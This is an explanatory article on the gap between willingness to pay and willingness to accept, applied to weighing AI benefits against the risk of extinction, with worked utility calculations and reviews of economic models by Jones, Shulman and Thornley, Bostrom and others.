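# Willingness to pay and willingness to accept in trading AI benefits against catastrophe risk

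## What the two questions ask

Willingness to pay (WTP) and willingness to accept (WTA) are two measures of what something is worth to a person. WTP is the most the person would give up to get an improvement or prevent a harm. WTA is the least the person would accept to bear a harm or go without an improvement. Economists use both to value things that have no market price, such as a lower chance of dying. For risks to life, WTA tends to be far higher than WTP, though one might expect the two to be about equal. When a researcher or a government weighs the benefits of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) against some chance of catastrophe, the value people seem to put on safety may therefore depend on which measure is used.

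The economist Richard Thaler gave the best-known example in 1980. One question was how much people would pay to remove a 1-in-1,000 risk they already faced of dying from a disease. The other was how much they would have to be paid to take on the same risk voluntarily. The two questions differ only in whether the person already faces the risk. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, reported that people demanded about ten to a hundred times what they would pay.

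The result has held up. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, put a version of Thaler's problem to a sample of 2,058 Americans, each of whom saw only one form of it. In the payment form of the questionnaire, respondents imagine that someone exposed them to a rare virus at the movies last week. They have a 1-in-1,000 chance of developing an incurable illness, and an injection taken now would prevent it, but supplies are short and go to the highest bidder. In the volunteer form, medical researchers want people to test a vaccine that carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of giving them a fatal disease, and respondents name the lowest payment they would need. Both groups picked from the same ten amounts, running from $10 to "$5,000,000 or more". Average WTA was higher than average WTP, and it was higher again when the same people answered the same form about two weeks later. (A further group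 priced a treatment that did not bring certainty, and offered less than the people who could buy their way out of the risk completely.)

The two forms differ in more than whether money is paid or received. People catch a virus at the movies by bad luck but choose to join a trial, and some of the extra money they ask for may be compensation for that choice. The top answer also combines people who want $5 million with people who would refuse any sum. But the payment form offers a cheap long-term loan, which should make WTP less limited by a small bank balance. So the experiment is good evidence that a gap exists and weaker evidence about its exact size.

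### From an answer to a price for risk

Economists turn answers of this kind into the value of a statistical life (VSL), the money people trade for a small change in their risk of death, divided by that change. Suppose 1,000 people would each pay $10,000 to remove a 1-in-1,000 risk of death. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent what would be, on average, one death, so the VSL is $10 million. Conversely, with a VSL of $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth 0.01 × $10 million, or $100,000, to each person who faces it.

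The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of death. A VSL of $10 million does not mean that anyone has agreed to die for that amount. A 1% risk is already ten times the risk in Thaler's example. At 10%, multiplying the risk by the VSL gives $1 million, which most people could not pay however much they wanted to live.

The value of a statistical life (VSL) also depends on which question people answer. Someone who would pay $1,000 for the injection has a VSL of $1 million. If the same person would want $100,000 to join the vaccine trial, the VSL is $100 million. An analyst who reports a single VSL has therefore chosen one of the two questions, perhaps without noticing.

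Thaler's answers, and those in the 2025 repeat, are stated preferences, which means that researchers infer the values from replies to hypothetical questions rather than from actual purchases. People may not act as they say they would. Researchers still use the method partly because, as Viscusi and Huber (2011) point out in *Reference-Dependent Valuations of Risk*, it lets them ask about health risks that they could never inflict on anyone in an experiment. They have hardly any alternative when studying an AI catastrophe, since people can't buy a lower chance of one.

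### Four measures for one good

Willingness to pay and willingness to accept each come in two forms, depending on whether the person would gain or lose a good, such as safer tap water.

- **WTP for a gain.** A resident has ordinary water. What is the most she would pay for the safer kind?
- **WTA to go without the gain.** She has ordinary water and is about to get the safer kind. What is the least she would take in its place?
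- **WTP to prevent a loss.** She has the safer water and is about to lose it. What is the most she would pay to keep it?
- **WTA to bear the loss.** She has the safer water. What is the least she would take to put up with ordinary water?

Welfare economists call WTP for a gain and WTA to bear a loss the *compensating variation*, because the money cancels out the change and returns the person to her original wellbeing. They call WTP to prevent a loss and WTA to go without a gain the *equivalent variation*. In these cases the change does not happen, and the money changes her wellbeing as much as it would have.

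A little notation helps to show what is at stake. Write u(y, s) for her wellbeing with income y and safety s, where s₁ is the safer water and s₀ the ordinary kind. If wellbeing depends only on where she ends up, both versions of WTP solve one equation:

u(y − WTP, s₁) = u(y, s₀)

and both versions of WTA solve another:

u(y + WTA, s₀) = u(y, s₁)

So in standard theory there are only two numbers here, whatever the names suggest. The two should be nearly equal when the sums are too small to make a person noticeably richer or poorer. Kahneman and colleagues tested this prediction.

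All four can differ when people judge changes against a reference point, the state from which they count gains and losses. A resident who regards the safer water as already hers will treat ordinary water as a loss. If she also gives a loss more weight than a gain of the same size (loss aversion), she will want more money to give up the safer water than she would have paid to get it.

A reference point is psychological, while an entitlement is a legal or accepted right to a given state, such as being free of an imposed risk. The two need not match. If residents are entitled to safe water, a company that wants to degrade it has to pay them at least their WTA. Without that right, the residents have to buy the safety themselves, at a price up to their WTP.

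### The same pair of futures, asked both ways

With AI, the good is safety, and a person "pays" for it by giving up some of AI's benefits, such as higher incomes, new cures and useful services. In one possible future, the plain future, there is no advanced AI, incomes and medicine improve at their usual pace, and there is no risk of an AI catastrophe. In another, the AI future, average incomes twenty years from now are double what they would otherwise have been and doctors can cure most cancers, but there is some chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone.

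A give-up question is one in which people would sacrifice AI benefits in return for a lower risk of catastrophe, which makes it a WTP question:

> The world is on course for the AI future. How high would the risk of catastrophe have to be before you would give up the benefits to eliminate it?

A take-on question is one in which people would accept a higher risk of catastrophe in return for AI benefits, which makes it a WTA question:

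> The world is on course for the plain future. What is the highest chance of catastrophe you would accept to get the benefits of AI?

Both are attempts to find a person's break-even risk, the probability of catastrophe at which she is indifferent between having the AI benefits with the risk and having neither. If she weighs outcomes by their probabilities, the break-even risk p solves

(1 − p) × u(AI benefits) + p × u(catastrophe) = u(neither)

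which rearranges to

p = [u(AI benefits) − u(neither)] / [u(AI benefits) − u(catastrophe)]

Put catastrophe at 0, the plain future at 100 and the AI future at 105. Then p is 5/105, or just under 5%. (The numbers are invented, and a great deal hangs on them.)

That formula does not depend on where the world is heading now. Both questions compare the same two futures, so someone who cares only about outcomes should give the same percentage to both. Suppose someone instead answers 5% to the give-up question and 0.5% to the take-on question. At a 2% risk, her choice would then depend on the world's current course. She would keep the AI future if the world were already heading for it and refuse it if the world were not.

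The benefits are the same in both questions, so she trades ten times as much benefit per percentage point of risk at 0.5% as at 5%, which makes her WTA ten times her WTP. That ratio is at the bottom of Thaler's range, but his range is for cash and a private 1-in-1,000 risk, and there is no particular reason to think it carries over to a risk that everyone shares.

The benefits are fixed here, and the respondent names the risk. An interviewer could instead fix the risk, say at 2%, and ask how much of the AI benefits the respondent would give up to remove it, or how much she would need before taking it on. The choice matters because her two answers would then describe different futures, some richer than others, and even a person with no attachment to the starting point could give different amounts.

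Few people have a break-even risk in mind, and an open request for a percentage may get a guess. Viscusi and Huber used a method that could be adapted for AI. They offered respondents a choice between a cheaper option and a safer one, then made the preferred option steadily less attractive until the respondent switched or became indifferent. An AI version would start at, say, a 2% chance of catastrophe and move up or down from there. Viscusi and Huber also checked whether respondents were paying attention by setting aside those who persisted in choosing an option that was worse in one respect and no better in the other. About 90% of the sample passed. That check would be harder to use for AI, because someone who turns down the AI future at zero risk may understand the question and simply dislike the idea of living in that future.

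Both questions also rely on the phrase "on course for" to set the respondent's reference point, and it may not do so. In the Nobel lecture that Chicago Booth published, Thaler says people adapt to their present circumstances and experience life as gains and losses relative to them. He concedes that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, the psychologists behind this idea, never fully settled what the reference point is. Present circumstances match neither of the two futures, since people already have some AI services but do not have the cures. A respondent who reads the give-up question but judges from today will not feel that she is surrendering a cure for cancer, because she never had one. She may in effect be answering the take-on question.

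### Four combinations of cost and risk

In the give-up question, benefits and risk both fall, while in the take-on question both rise. Viscusi and Huber separated the two changes by giving cost and risk their own reference points. Each can go up or down from its reference point, which gives four combinations. In the AI case, "cost" means benefits lost, so "cost up" means fewer benefits and "cost down" means more.

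| Change from the starting point | Viscusi and Huber's term | What the person decides in the AI case |
|---|---|---|
| Cost up, risk down | WTP | Whether to give up AI benefits for a lower chance of catastrophe (the give-up question) |
| Cost down, risk up | WTA | Whether to accept a higher chance of catastrophe for more AI benefits (the take-on question) |
| Both up | Tradeoff among losses | Whether to lose some AI benefits or bear a higher chance of catastrophe, when one of the two must happen |
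| Both down | Tradeoff among gains | Whether to have more AI benefits or a lower chance of catastrophe, when either is on offer |

In the last two rows, the person gets only one of the two changes and chooses which. In the both-up version of Viscusi and Huber's survey, which dealt with stomach illness from tap water, aging pipes were about to raise the risk from 50 cases per 1,000 people to 70. Respondents could pay $100 a year to stay at 50, or pay nothing extra and live with 70. Someone indifferent between those options valued avoiding the 20 extra cases per 1,000 at $100 a year, or $5 for each 1-in-1,000 of risk. In the list of four measures, this is WTP to prevent a loss, and the both-down row is WTA to go without a gain.

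There are plausible AI examples of each. Suppose engineers discover that a widely used system is more dangerous than anyone thought. Its users can restrict it and lose some of its benefits, or keep using it as before and bear the extra risk. Either way, they are worse off than they believed. Or suppose a research advance makes systems easier to control. A developer could use it to offer more powerful services at the old level of risk, or keep the services as they are and reduce the risk.

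These combinations help explain a gap between WTP and WTA. If people demand far more AI benefits to take on a risk than they would give up to remove it, they might be unusually averse to new danger, or they might be reluctant to part with benefits they already count as theirs. Comparing the WTP and WTA rows alone cannot distinguish these explanations, because cost and risk both change direction between them. Comparing the WTP row with the both-up row changes only the direction of risk, and comparing it with the both-down row changes only the direction of cost. For tap water, Viscusi and Huber traced most of the gap to cost rather than risk.

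## The gap that standard economic theory predicts

A person's WTP and WTA can differ greatly even if she has no attachment to her starting point, because her wealth limits what she can pay but not what she can ask for. Someone with $50,000 might offer all of it for a life-saving operation and also refuse $5 million to go without it, since the money would be no use to her once she was dead. Before attributing a gap to this attachment, one has to know how large the gap would be for someone who cares only about where she ends up. Such a person should show almost no gap for everyday goods, but for a catastrophe that kills everyone, the gap depends on the size of the risk, and her WTA can be infinite.

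### Why the gap should usually be small

Suppose a resident would accept $100, and no less, to go without safer tap water. With the $100 in hand she is exactly as well off as she would have been with the water. If someone now offered to sell her the water, $100 is the most she would pay. So her WTA is the same number as her WTP, provided one measures the WTP after she has become $100 richer. Writing WTP(y) for what she would pay at income y:

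WTA = WTP(y + WTA)

In *Hicksian Welfare Measures and the Normative Endowment Effect*, Weber (2010) proved this for almost any kind of change, as long as more income always makes the person better off.

In standard theory, the whole gap is an income effect, meaning that richer people will usually pay more for the same thing. An extra $100 makes little difference. If the resident earns $50,000 and her WTP rises in proportion to her income, $100 makes her 0.2% richer and adds about 20 cents to what she would pay. Her WTA is $100 and her WTP is about $99.80.

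The economist Robert Willig showed in 1976 that the difference between WTP and WTA is likely to be small when the price of an ordinary good changes. Alan Randall and John Stoll extended the analysis in 1980 to changes in how much of a good people have, which is closer to the case of safety. Many economists took these results to mean that the two amounts should be nearly equal for almost anything.

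### Goods with no substitute

Hanemann (1991), in *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, argued that this was a misreading. He showed that the gap can be anything from zero to infinity, depending on how easily other goods can replace the one being traded. Someone who gives up a candy bar can buy another, so she has no reason to ask for much more than the shop price, or to pay more than that to get one. If she gives up something that no shop sells, there is no shop price to limit what she asks. In Hanemann's formula, the gap depends on the income elasticity (how fast demand for the good rises with income) divided by the elasticity of substitution (how readily other goods replace it). As the good gets harder to replace, the elasticity of substitution falls toward zero and the gap grows without limit.

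This is compatible with the gap being an income effect. When nothing replaces the good, the compensation has to be large, and large compensation makes a person much richer, so the income effect is no longer small. Weber gives the extreme case, in which a person's wellbeing rises with income but levels off, and without the good it levels off below what she enjoys now. No amount of income can then make up for the loss, so her WTA is infinite, while her WTP stays finite.

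Survival has no substitute, so no amount of money can compensate someone for certain death. But money can compensate for a small reduction in the chance of surviving, as when people take slightly dangerous jobs for slightly higher pay. Linnerooth (1982), in *Murdering Statistical Lives*, describes money and survival as complements, like a car and fuel. The less likely a person is to be alive, the less an extra dollar is worth to her. Each equal increase in risk therefore takes more money to offset than the one before.

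*Resolving Differences in Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Shogren, Shin and colleagues, 1994) tested Hanemann's idea with real money and food in repeated auctions with 142 students at Iowa State University. Some students began with a small piece of candy and bid to upgrade it to a full-size bar, while others began with the bar and named the price they would accept to trade down. In the first round, average WTA was 51 cents and average WTP was 40 cents. By the fifth round, they were 37 and 39 cents, close to the difference in shop price.

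The same students then moved on to lunch. They could eat ordinary food, with its usual small chance of food poisoning, or food that had only a 1-in-100-million chance of making them ill. Here the gap stayed open over 20 rounds, and it persisted after the experimenters told them the odds. In the last four rounds, students bidding over salmonella would pay an average of 55 cents to upgrade and wanted $1.62 to trade down. (For some of the other germs, the demands varied so wildly that the difference was no longer statistically significant.)

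Candy has many substitutes and health has few, so the pattern matches Hanemann's prediction. The size of the gap is harder to explain. Receiving $1.62 does not make a student noticeably richer, so there is no obvious reason it should triple what she would pay for a safer lunch.

Horowitz and McConnell (2000), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay and the Income Effect*, turned this difficulty into a general test. They used an approximation that the economist Robert Sugden had derived from the link between WTA and WTP:

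1 − WTP/WTA ≈ the rise in WTP from one more dollar of income

If people want three times as much to give up a mug as they would pay for one, the right-hand side is 0.67, so someone who won $100 in a lottery would be willing to put $67 of it toward the mug. Across 45 studies of various goods, WTA averaged about seven times WTP, which implies that people would put 86 cents of every extra dollar toward the good on offer. Surveys that measure this effect directly find a far smaller one. In those that Horowitz and McConnell reviewed, a 1% rise in income usually raised WTP by less than 1%, but it would have to raise WTP by 80% or more to produce the observed gaps.

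Graves (2009), in *The Simple Analytics of the WTA-WTP Disparity for Public Goods*, offers an explanation of the gap that is consistent with standard theory for goods that everyone shares, such as clean air. Graves argues that people work to earn money for things they can buy. Because they can't buy cleaner air individually, they don't earn the income they would have spent on it, and the WTP they state in surveys is too low. A lower chance of an AI catastrophe is also a shared good, so surveys about AI might understate WTP for the same reason. But the argument can't explain the gap for a safer lunch, which each student could buy separately, or for the injection in Thaler's problem.

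The test by Horowitz and McConnell is convincing when the stakes are small, but less convincing when a large gap involves a serious risk of catastrophe. Spending 86 cents of each extra dollar on mugs would be absurd, but a person with a 10% chance of dying might sensibly want to spend most of an extra dollar on staying alive.

### A worked example

How large a gap should a serious risk produce? The calculations that follow are original illustrations and not published estimates. They use a scale on which death is worth 0 and a person's present consumption is 1. The value of being alive comes from Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, who puts a year of life at about six times a year's consumption for the average American ($250,000 against $40,000). Present wellbeing is therefore 6. A simple formula that fits is

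u(c) = 7 − 1/c

where c is consumption. Doubling consumption raises wellbeing from 6 to 6.5, and multiplying it by ten raises it to 6.9. It never reaches 7. This is bounded utility, an assumption that wellbeing has a ceiling which no amount of consumption can exceed.

Now let p be the probability of a catastrophe that kills everyone. Suppose a person already faces this risk and can remove it by giving up a share w of her consumption for good. The most she would give up leaves her just as well off, safe and poorer, as she was before:

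u(1 − w) = (1 − p) × u(1)

7 − 1/(1 − w) = 6 × (1 − p)

w = 6p / (1 + 6p)

Suppose instead that she is safe, and someone offers her a permanent rise in consumption, a, for taking on the risk. The least she would accept solves

(1 − p) × u(1 + a) = u(1)

(1 − p) × [7 − 1/(1 + a)] = 6

a = 6p / (1 − 7p)

The formulas for WTP and WTA have the same numerator. As the risk rises, the denominator for WTP also rises, which limits WTP, while the denominator for WTA falls toward zero.

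Economists also often use a logarithmic formula, u(c) = 6 + log c, where log is the natural logarithm. It too sets present wellbeing at 6, but it has no ceiling, because each doubling of consumption adds the same 0.69. The same steps give w = 1 − e^(−6p) and a = e^(6p/(1 − p)) − 1. The table shows both sets of answers as percentages of present consumption.

| Risk of catastrophe | WTP, bounded | WTA, bounded | WTP, logarithmic | WTA, logarithmic |
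|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.60% | 0.60% | 0.60% | 0.60% |
| 1% | 5.7% | 6.5% | 5.8% | 6.2% |
| 5% | 23% | 46% | 26% | 37% |
| 10% | 37.5% | 200% | 45% | 95% |
| 20% | 55% | No amount is enough | 70% | 348% |

At 0.1%, the risk in Thaler's problem, the bounded formula gives a WTA only about 1% higher than WTP. So if people can spread the payment over their lives, standard theory explains almost none of the tenfold to hundredfold gap in their answers, even though survival has no substitute. With bounded utility, WTA does not reach ten times WTP until the risk is nearly 12%.

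At a 10% risk the gap is large, even though nobody has made a mistake. The person who demands a 200% increase in consumption to accept the risk will be three times as rich once she has it, and she would then pay the whole increase to remove the risk. Her WTP rises from 37.5% of her present consumption to 200% because she is richer. Over that range, it rises by an average of 81 cents for each extra dollar she has.

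### The risk that no payment can offset

With bounded utility, the required compensation becomes infinite at a risk of 1 in 7, or about 14.3%. A safe life at present consumption has a utility of 6. A life of limitless consumption has a utility of at most 7, so a 6/7 chance of it is worth at most 6. At any higher risk, the gamble is worse than declining it, however large the benefits. Linnerooth calls this kind of limit the maximum-acceptable risk and argues that most people probably have one below certain death.

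The person's price is infinite even though she places a finite value on her life. At a risk of 1 in 7 she loses 6/7 of a unit of wellbeing, which is modest on this scale, but consumption can't make up for the loss. She would benefit from extra consumption only in the futures where she survives, and in those she is already close to the ceiling on wellbeing.

The limit depends on how much extra consumption could improve life. *Your Money or Your Life* (Smith and Keeney, 2005) presents a model to help people decide about medical treatment and safety, and illustrates it with Jack, a 30-year-old professor who can expect about 44 more years in perfect health. Even unlimited wealth would be worth only about two of those years to him, so no payment could compensate him for an immediate risk of death above about 4.5% (1.97 years divided by 44.15). That is less than a third of the limit in the worked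 example. But Jack's figures are sensitive to an assumption about how much financial risk he tolerates. Doubling that tolerance more than halves the price he puts on a year of life, and halving it multiplies the price by about eight.

Linnerooth's argument assumes a "lone bachelor" who has no one to leave money to. This is a serious simplification for private risks, since a parent might accept a dangerous job to provide for her children. It fits a catastrophe that kills everyone better, because the children die too. The worked example is weak in a different way because it counts the benefits of AI only as consumption, while cures that lengthened people's lives would be worth something even to a person near the ceiling.

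With logarithmic utility there is no such limit, and a large enough increase in wealth would compensate for any risk short of certainty. For a 50% risk of human extinction, the world would have to become about 400 times as rich as it is now. It is doubtful that anyone would accept that trade, but evidence from ordinary life can't settle the question, since nobody has lived at 400 times present consumption.

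### Why WTA is the less certain number

The logarithmic and bounded formulas differ in curvature, meaning how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as consumption rises. More curvature lowers WTP because cuts in consumption hurt more, so a person will give up less for safety. It raises WTA because increases benefit her less, so she needs a larger one to accept the risk. At a 10% risk, moving from the logarithmic to the bounded formula lowers WTP from 45% to 37.5% and raises WTA from 95% to 200%.

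A formula with still more curvature, u(c) = 6.5 − 1/(2c²), lowers WTP at the same risk to 33%, and no compensation is then enough to make the risk acceptable. So an economist who is unsure which of the three formulas is right can conclude that WTP for removing a 10% risk is between a third and a half of consumption, but only that WTA is at least 95%.

The way WTP changes with income provides some indirect evidence on curvature. If everyone's consumption doubled, the amount a person would pay to remove a tiny risk would rise more than fourfold with the bounded formula and a little over twofold with the logarithmic one. The increase is even steeper in Jack's case. The price he puts on a year of life at 40 is more than three times as high if he has just received tenure as if he has not, though the difference in salary is only $20,000. In the surveys that Horowitz and McConnell reviewed, WTP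 rose less than in proportion to income, which appears to favor the logarithmic formula and so a smaller gap. But several of those surveys were about the environment rather than survival, and comparing richer and poorer people today may reveal little about a world in which everyone is twice as rich.

### One pair of futures, one break-even risk

Under standard theory, a large risk alone does not imply a large gap between answers to the give-up and take-on questions about AI. The table's WTP columns describe someone at present consumption who bears the risk of catastrophe without any benefits in return, and who chooses between that and a safe but poorer life. The WTA columns describe someone at present consumption who chooses between staying safe and becoming richer at some risk. These are different pairs of futures, so there is no reason to expect the same number from both.

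In the AI questions the pair stays the same. Suppose AI doubles consumption, and take the bounded formula. The AI future is worth 6.5 if no catastrophe happens, and the plain future is worth 6. The person is indifferent when

(1 − p) × 6.5 = 6

p = 1 − 6/6.5 = 7.7%

That is her answer to both the give-up question and the take-on question. Logarithmic utility gives a break-even risk of 10.4%, again for both questions. Larger benefits raise the break-even risk, but the two answers remain equal. If AI multiplied consumption by ten, the break-even risk would be 13% with the bounded formula and 28% with the logarithmic one.

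Income effects have not gone away, but they now cancel. A person in the plain future needs her consumption to rise from 1 to 2 before she will accept a 7.7% risk. A person in the AI future, with consumption of 2 and that same risk, would go back down to 1 to be rid of it. This is the equality that Weber proved: WTA from the poorer starting point matches WTP from the richer one. (In percentages it looks like a gap, since one person gains 100% and the other gives up 50%, but the amount is the same.)

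She will switch at the same risk in both questions as long as her ranking of the two futures does not depend on where she starts. This holds even if she does not weigh outcomes by their probabilities. She might, for example, dread extinction out of proportion to its likelihood, or treat any risk below 1% as zero.

This property no longer holds if a researcher fixes the risk and asks about the benefits. At a 5% risk, a person in the plain future would want her consumption to rise by 0.46 before accepting the risk. A person already in the AI future would give up 0.79 to remove it, because her consumption starts at 2. Here WTP is higher than WTA, the reverse of the usual gap, though both answers come from the same bounded formula. A researcher using this method could find a gap in either direction among consistent people.

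So if people answer 5% to the give-up question and 0.5% to the take-on question, income, substitutes and curvature can't explain the difference. If both questions compare the same two futures, the difference needs another explanation, such as loss aversion. The futures might differ, though, because turning back from AI could be costly, for instance if companies had already reorganized around it. The plain future in the give-up question would then be poorer than the one in the take-on question. If turning back cost 5% of present consumption, the break-even risk in the give-up question would rise from 7.7% to 8.5%. For this cost alone to make it ten times the take-on answer, abandoning AI would have to leave people with less than a fifth of what they consume today.

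## What economic models of AI risk have asked

Most economic models of AI risk address only one of the two questions. Some economists start from a world without advanced AI and work out how much risk its benefits would justify, which is a take-on question. Others assume that AI is coming and work out how much people should sacrifice to make it safer, which is a give-up question. The conclusions range from near-total caution to accepting a 1-in-3 chance of extinction, depending on what people are trading and on assumptions about how much extra consumption improves a life. Loss aversion can't explain this range, because the people in these models care only about outcomes.

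### How much risk faster growth can justify

In 2023, Jones imagined an AI that raises consumption at a rate g for each year it runs, with a probability δ each year of killing everyone. Society chooses how long to run it. Another year is worthwhile as long as the expected loss of life is no greater than the extra growth:

δ × v(c) ≤ g

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It starts at 6, as in the worked example, and rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and an extra dollar does less for them. Society should stop at the level of consumption c where

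v(c) = g/δ

Suppose growth is 10% a year and the risk is 1% a year. Jones made up the risk figures for illustration. Then g/δ is 10, so society should run the AI until the value of a year of life has risen from 6 to 10. With logarithmic utility, v(c) = 6 + log c, which rises so slowly that consumption has to reach 55 times its present level. That takes 40 years, and the chance that everyone dies during that time is 1 in 3.

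The bounded formula from the worked example corresponds to a risk aversion of 2. Risk aversion measures the curvature of the utility function, and logarithmic utility has a value of 1. With a risk aversion of 2, v(c) = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% higher than today. Society stops after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. With a risk aversion of 3, it stops at a total risk of 2%.

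If the annual risk is 2% instead, g/δ is 5. At average American consumption, the value of a year of life, v(c), is already above 5, so society should not use the AI at all, even with logarithmic utility. Under the same utility function, someone living on less than about 37% of that average, or $15,000 a year, has a v(c) below 5 and would still want to use the AI.

Society stops when the benefit of one more year no longer justifies that year's added risk. At that point the total benefits still outweigh the total risk, so the totals of 1 in 3 and 4% are below the break-even level. With logarithmic utility, people would accept a single risk of up to 40% for the same 55-fold rise in consumption.

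Jones also calculated break-even risks directly, for an AI that carries a one-time risk of killing everyone when society adopts it. Jones assumed that, without AI, consumption would grow by 2% a year and people would live for 100 years on average.

| Risk aversion | AI raises growth to 10% | AI makes consumption infinite at once | AI raises growth to 10% and doubles life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|
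| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With a risk aversion of 2, even infinite consumption justifies a risk of at most 1 in 14. That is half the 1-in-7 limit in the worked example, because here people would also get richer without AI and so have less to gain from it.

Longer lives make a much bigger difference. A cure for cancer and an AI catastrophe both change a person's chance of being alive, so the benefit of a cure does not shrink as the person approaches the ceiling on wellbeing. This result assumes that a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones notes that many people would disagree, which would make their break-even risks lower.

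### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, assumes that AI is coming and asks how much people should invest in making it less dangerous. The paper opens with a comparison to the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP while facing a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large, so a similar sacrifice might be worthwhile.

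The comparison is suggestive at best, and Jones says there is little sense that 4% was the right amount. That amount would also imply a rather low value of a statistical life. With GDP of $85,000 per person, 4% is $3,400. If that had removed the whole 0.3% risk, the implied value would be about $1.1 million, compared with the $10 million or more that American agencies use.

The main argument rests on a model in which people spend a share s of income on safety for some years, after which a catastrophe either happens or doesn't. The best share satisfies

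s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V

where η is the percentage fall in risk from a 1% increase in spending, δ is the risk of extinction, and V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. A VSL of $10 million is about 180 years of consumption at $56,000 a year. Taking 0.01 for η and 1% for δ, Jones gets 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8% of GDP.

In the full version, η and δ change with spending. The baseline assumptions are:

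- The risk is 1% if nobody spends anything, and it arrives after ten years.
- Spending can remove at most half of the risk. A sum equal to one year's GDP would remove half of that half, which would leave a risk of 0.75%.
- Risk aversion is 2, and people discount the future by 1% a year.
- Future generations count for nothing.

The best share to spend on reducing the risk is then 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade. It falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, and rises to 29.5% if people also care about a future population the size of today's. Jones then drew the uncertain parameters at random 10 million times, with initial risks between 0% and 2%. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP across these draws. It was zero in a third of them, usually because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

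These shares look too high for the risks that go with them. Jones estimates that removing all the risk that money can remove is worth 60% of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would cost 158% of one year's GDP and remove only part of that risk. The equation appears to weigh the effect of ten years of spending against only one year's lost consumption. Counting the cost in all ten years has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. The best share at a 1% risk is then zero, and 15.8% is the best share at a 10% risk.

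Heavy spending may still be justified after this correction, but only if the risk is larger. In a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. At a 5% risk, the corrected share is 8.3%. In slides from August 2025, Jones made a more modest claim, that spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion, is straightforward to justify.

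In this model, people reduce the risk by giving up ordinary consumption, and AI still arrives on schedule. Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, doubted that spending on safety and the pace of AI development are separate choices, since most proposals for reducing the risk would affect development. If the two are linked, people give up earlier cures and faster growth for safety, as well as money.

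### Scaling up the value of a statistical life

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, ask how much to give up for a lower risk of catastrophe, without using a model of utility. They take the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already use for road safety and apply it to catastrophes that would kill at least 5 billion people, whether the cause is AI, an engineered pandemic or nuclear war. They propose a package of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and assume it would cut the risk of such a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

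Five billion deaths would be at least 5/9 of the world's population, so each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7% a year for a decade reduces this to $646 billion, which is still well above the cost. The calculation excludes future generations and everyone outside the United States.

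The 0.1 figure is the weak point, because Shulman and Thornley argue that it is a low bar but do not derive it. The package would break even at about 0.06, which leaves some room for error. Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, and at most about $10 billion would go to AI safety and governance. The result is therefore stronger evidence for spending to prevent catastrophes in general than for any particular AI budget.

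Multiplying by a value of a statistical life (VSL) is reasonable here because each person's risk changes so little. The package is worth about $3,900 to each American before discounting, which most could afford. Shulman and Thornley note that agencies often work from risk changes of around 1 in 10,000. A 10% risk is a thousand times larger, and using the same VSL for it assumes that every percentage point is worth the same.

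Scaling up a VSL overstates a person's WTP for removing a large risk. Someone with a VSL of $10 million who consumes $56,000 a year for another 40 years will consume $2.24 million in total. The $100,000 price of removing a 1% risk is less than 5% of that total, so she could pay it gradually. The $1 million price for a 10% risk is nearly half of the total, and the $2.5 million price for a 25% risk exceeds it. Long before the price reached $2.5 million, each further dollar would come out of food or housing, and she would stop paying.

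Simple scaling understates a person's willingness to accept, which is not limited by income. In the worked example, it values a 10% risk at 60% of consumption, while willingness to pay is 37.5% and willingness to accept is 200%.

People can pay even less to reduce a risk that everyone shares. One person can borrow to pay for her own safety, but the whole world has no one to borrow from. To spend more on safety before the risk arrives, everyone has to consume less in those years.

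Jones shows that a linear approximation can greatly overestimate how much to spend on safety. Treating the value of life and the returns to safety spending as constant suggests spending 40% of GDP, but Jones says the approximation is not valid for so large an amount. The full equation gives 15.8%. Most of the drop comes from diminishing returns to safety spending, and about five percentage points come from the fact that each further cut in consumption hurts more.

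### More recent models

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks whether to take on the risk of superintelligence when the future without it is much worse than in most models. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive today will eventually die without a great advance in medicine. Counting only people who already exist, he finds that even high risks of catastrophe are often worth accepting. In the simplest version, launching superintelligence increases life expectancy at any risk up to about 97%, though he does not present that as an acceptable level. The reasoning extends Jones's result for longer lives, and it depends on AI delivering them.

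It is also possible to fix the risk and ask how large the benefit must be. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) does this for a planner who acts on behalf of two rival developers. The planner should deploy the technology only if its value is above

V* = [I + 2(1 − π)D] / π

where π is the chance that deployment is safe, I is the cost of investment and D is the loss each rival would suffer in a catastrophe. If investment costs nothing and the risk is 10%, the benefit has to be at least 22% of D. Because D is a fixed sum, a large enough benefit can justify any risk short of certainty. That is a strong assumption, and bounded utility contradicts it.

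Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates what people would have to give up for safety. In one scenario, an AI developer spends its first months entirely on safety research and then develops its models at the usual speed. The chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. Gan does not convert the risk into money, so a policymaker would still need an estimate of willingness to pay to decide whether the trade is worthwhile.

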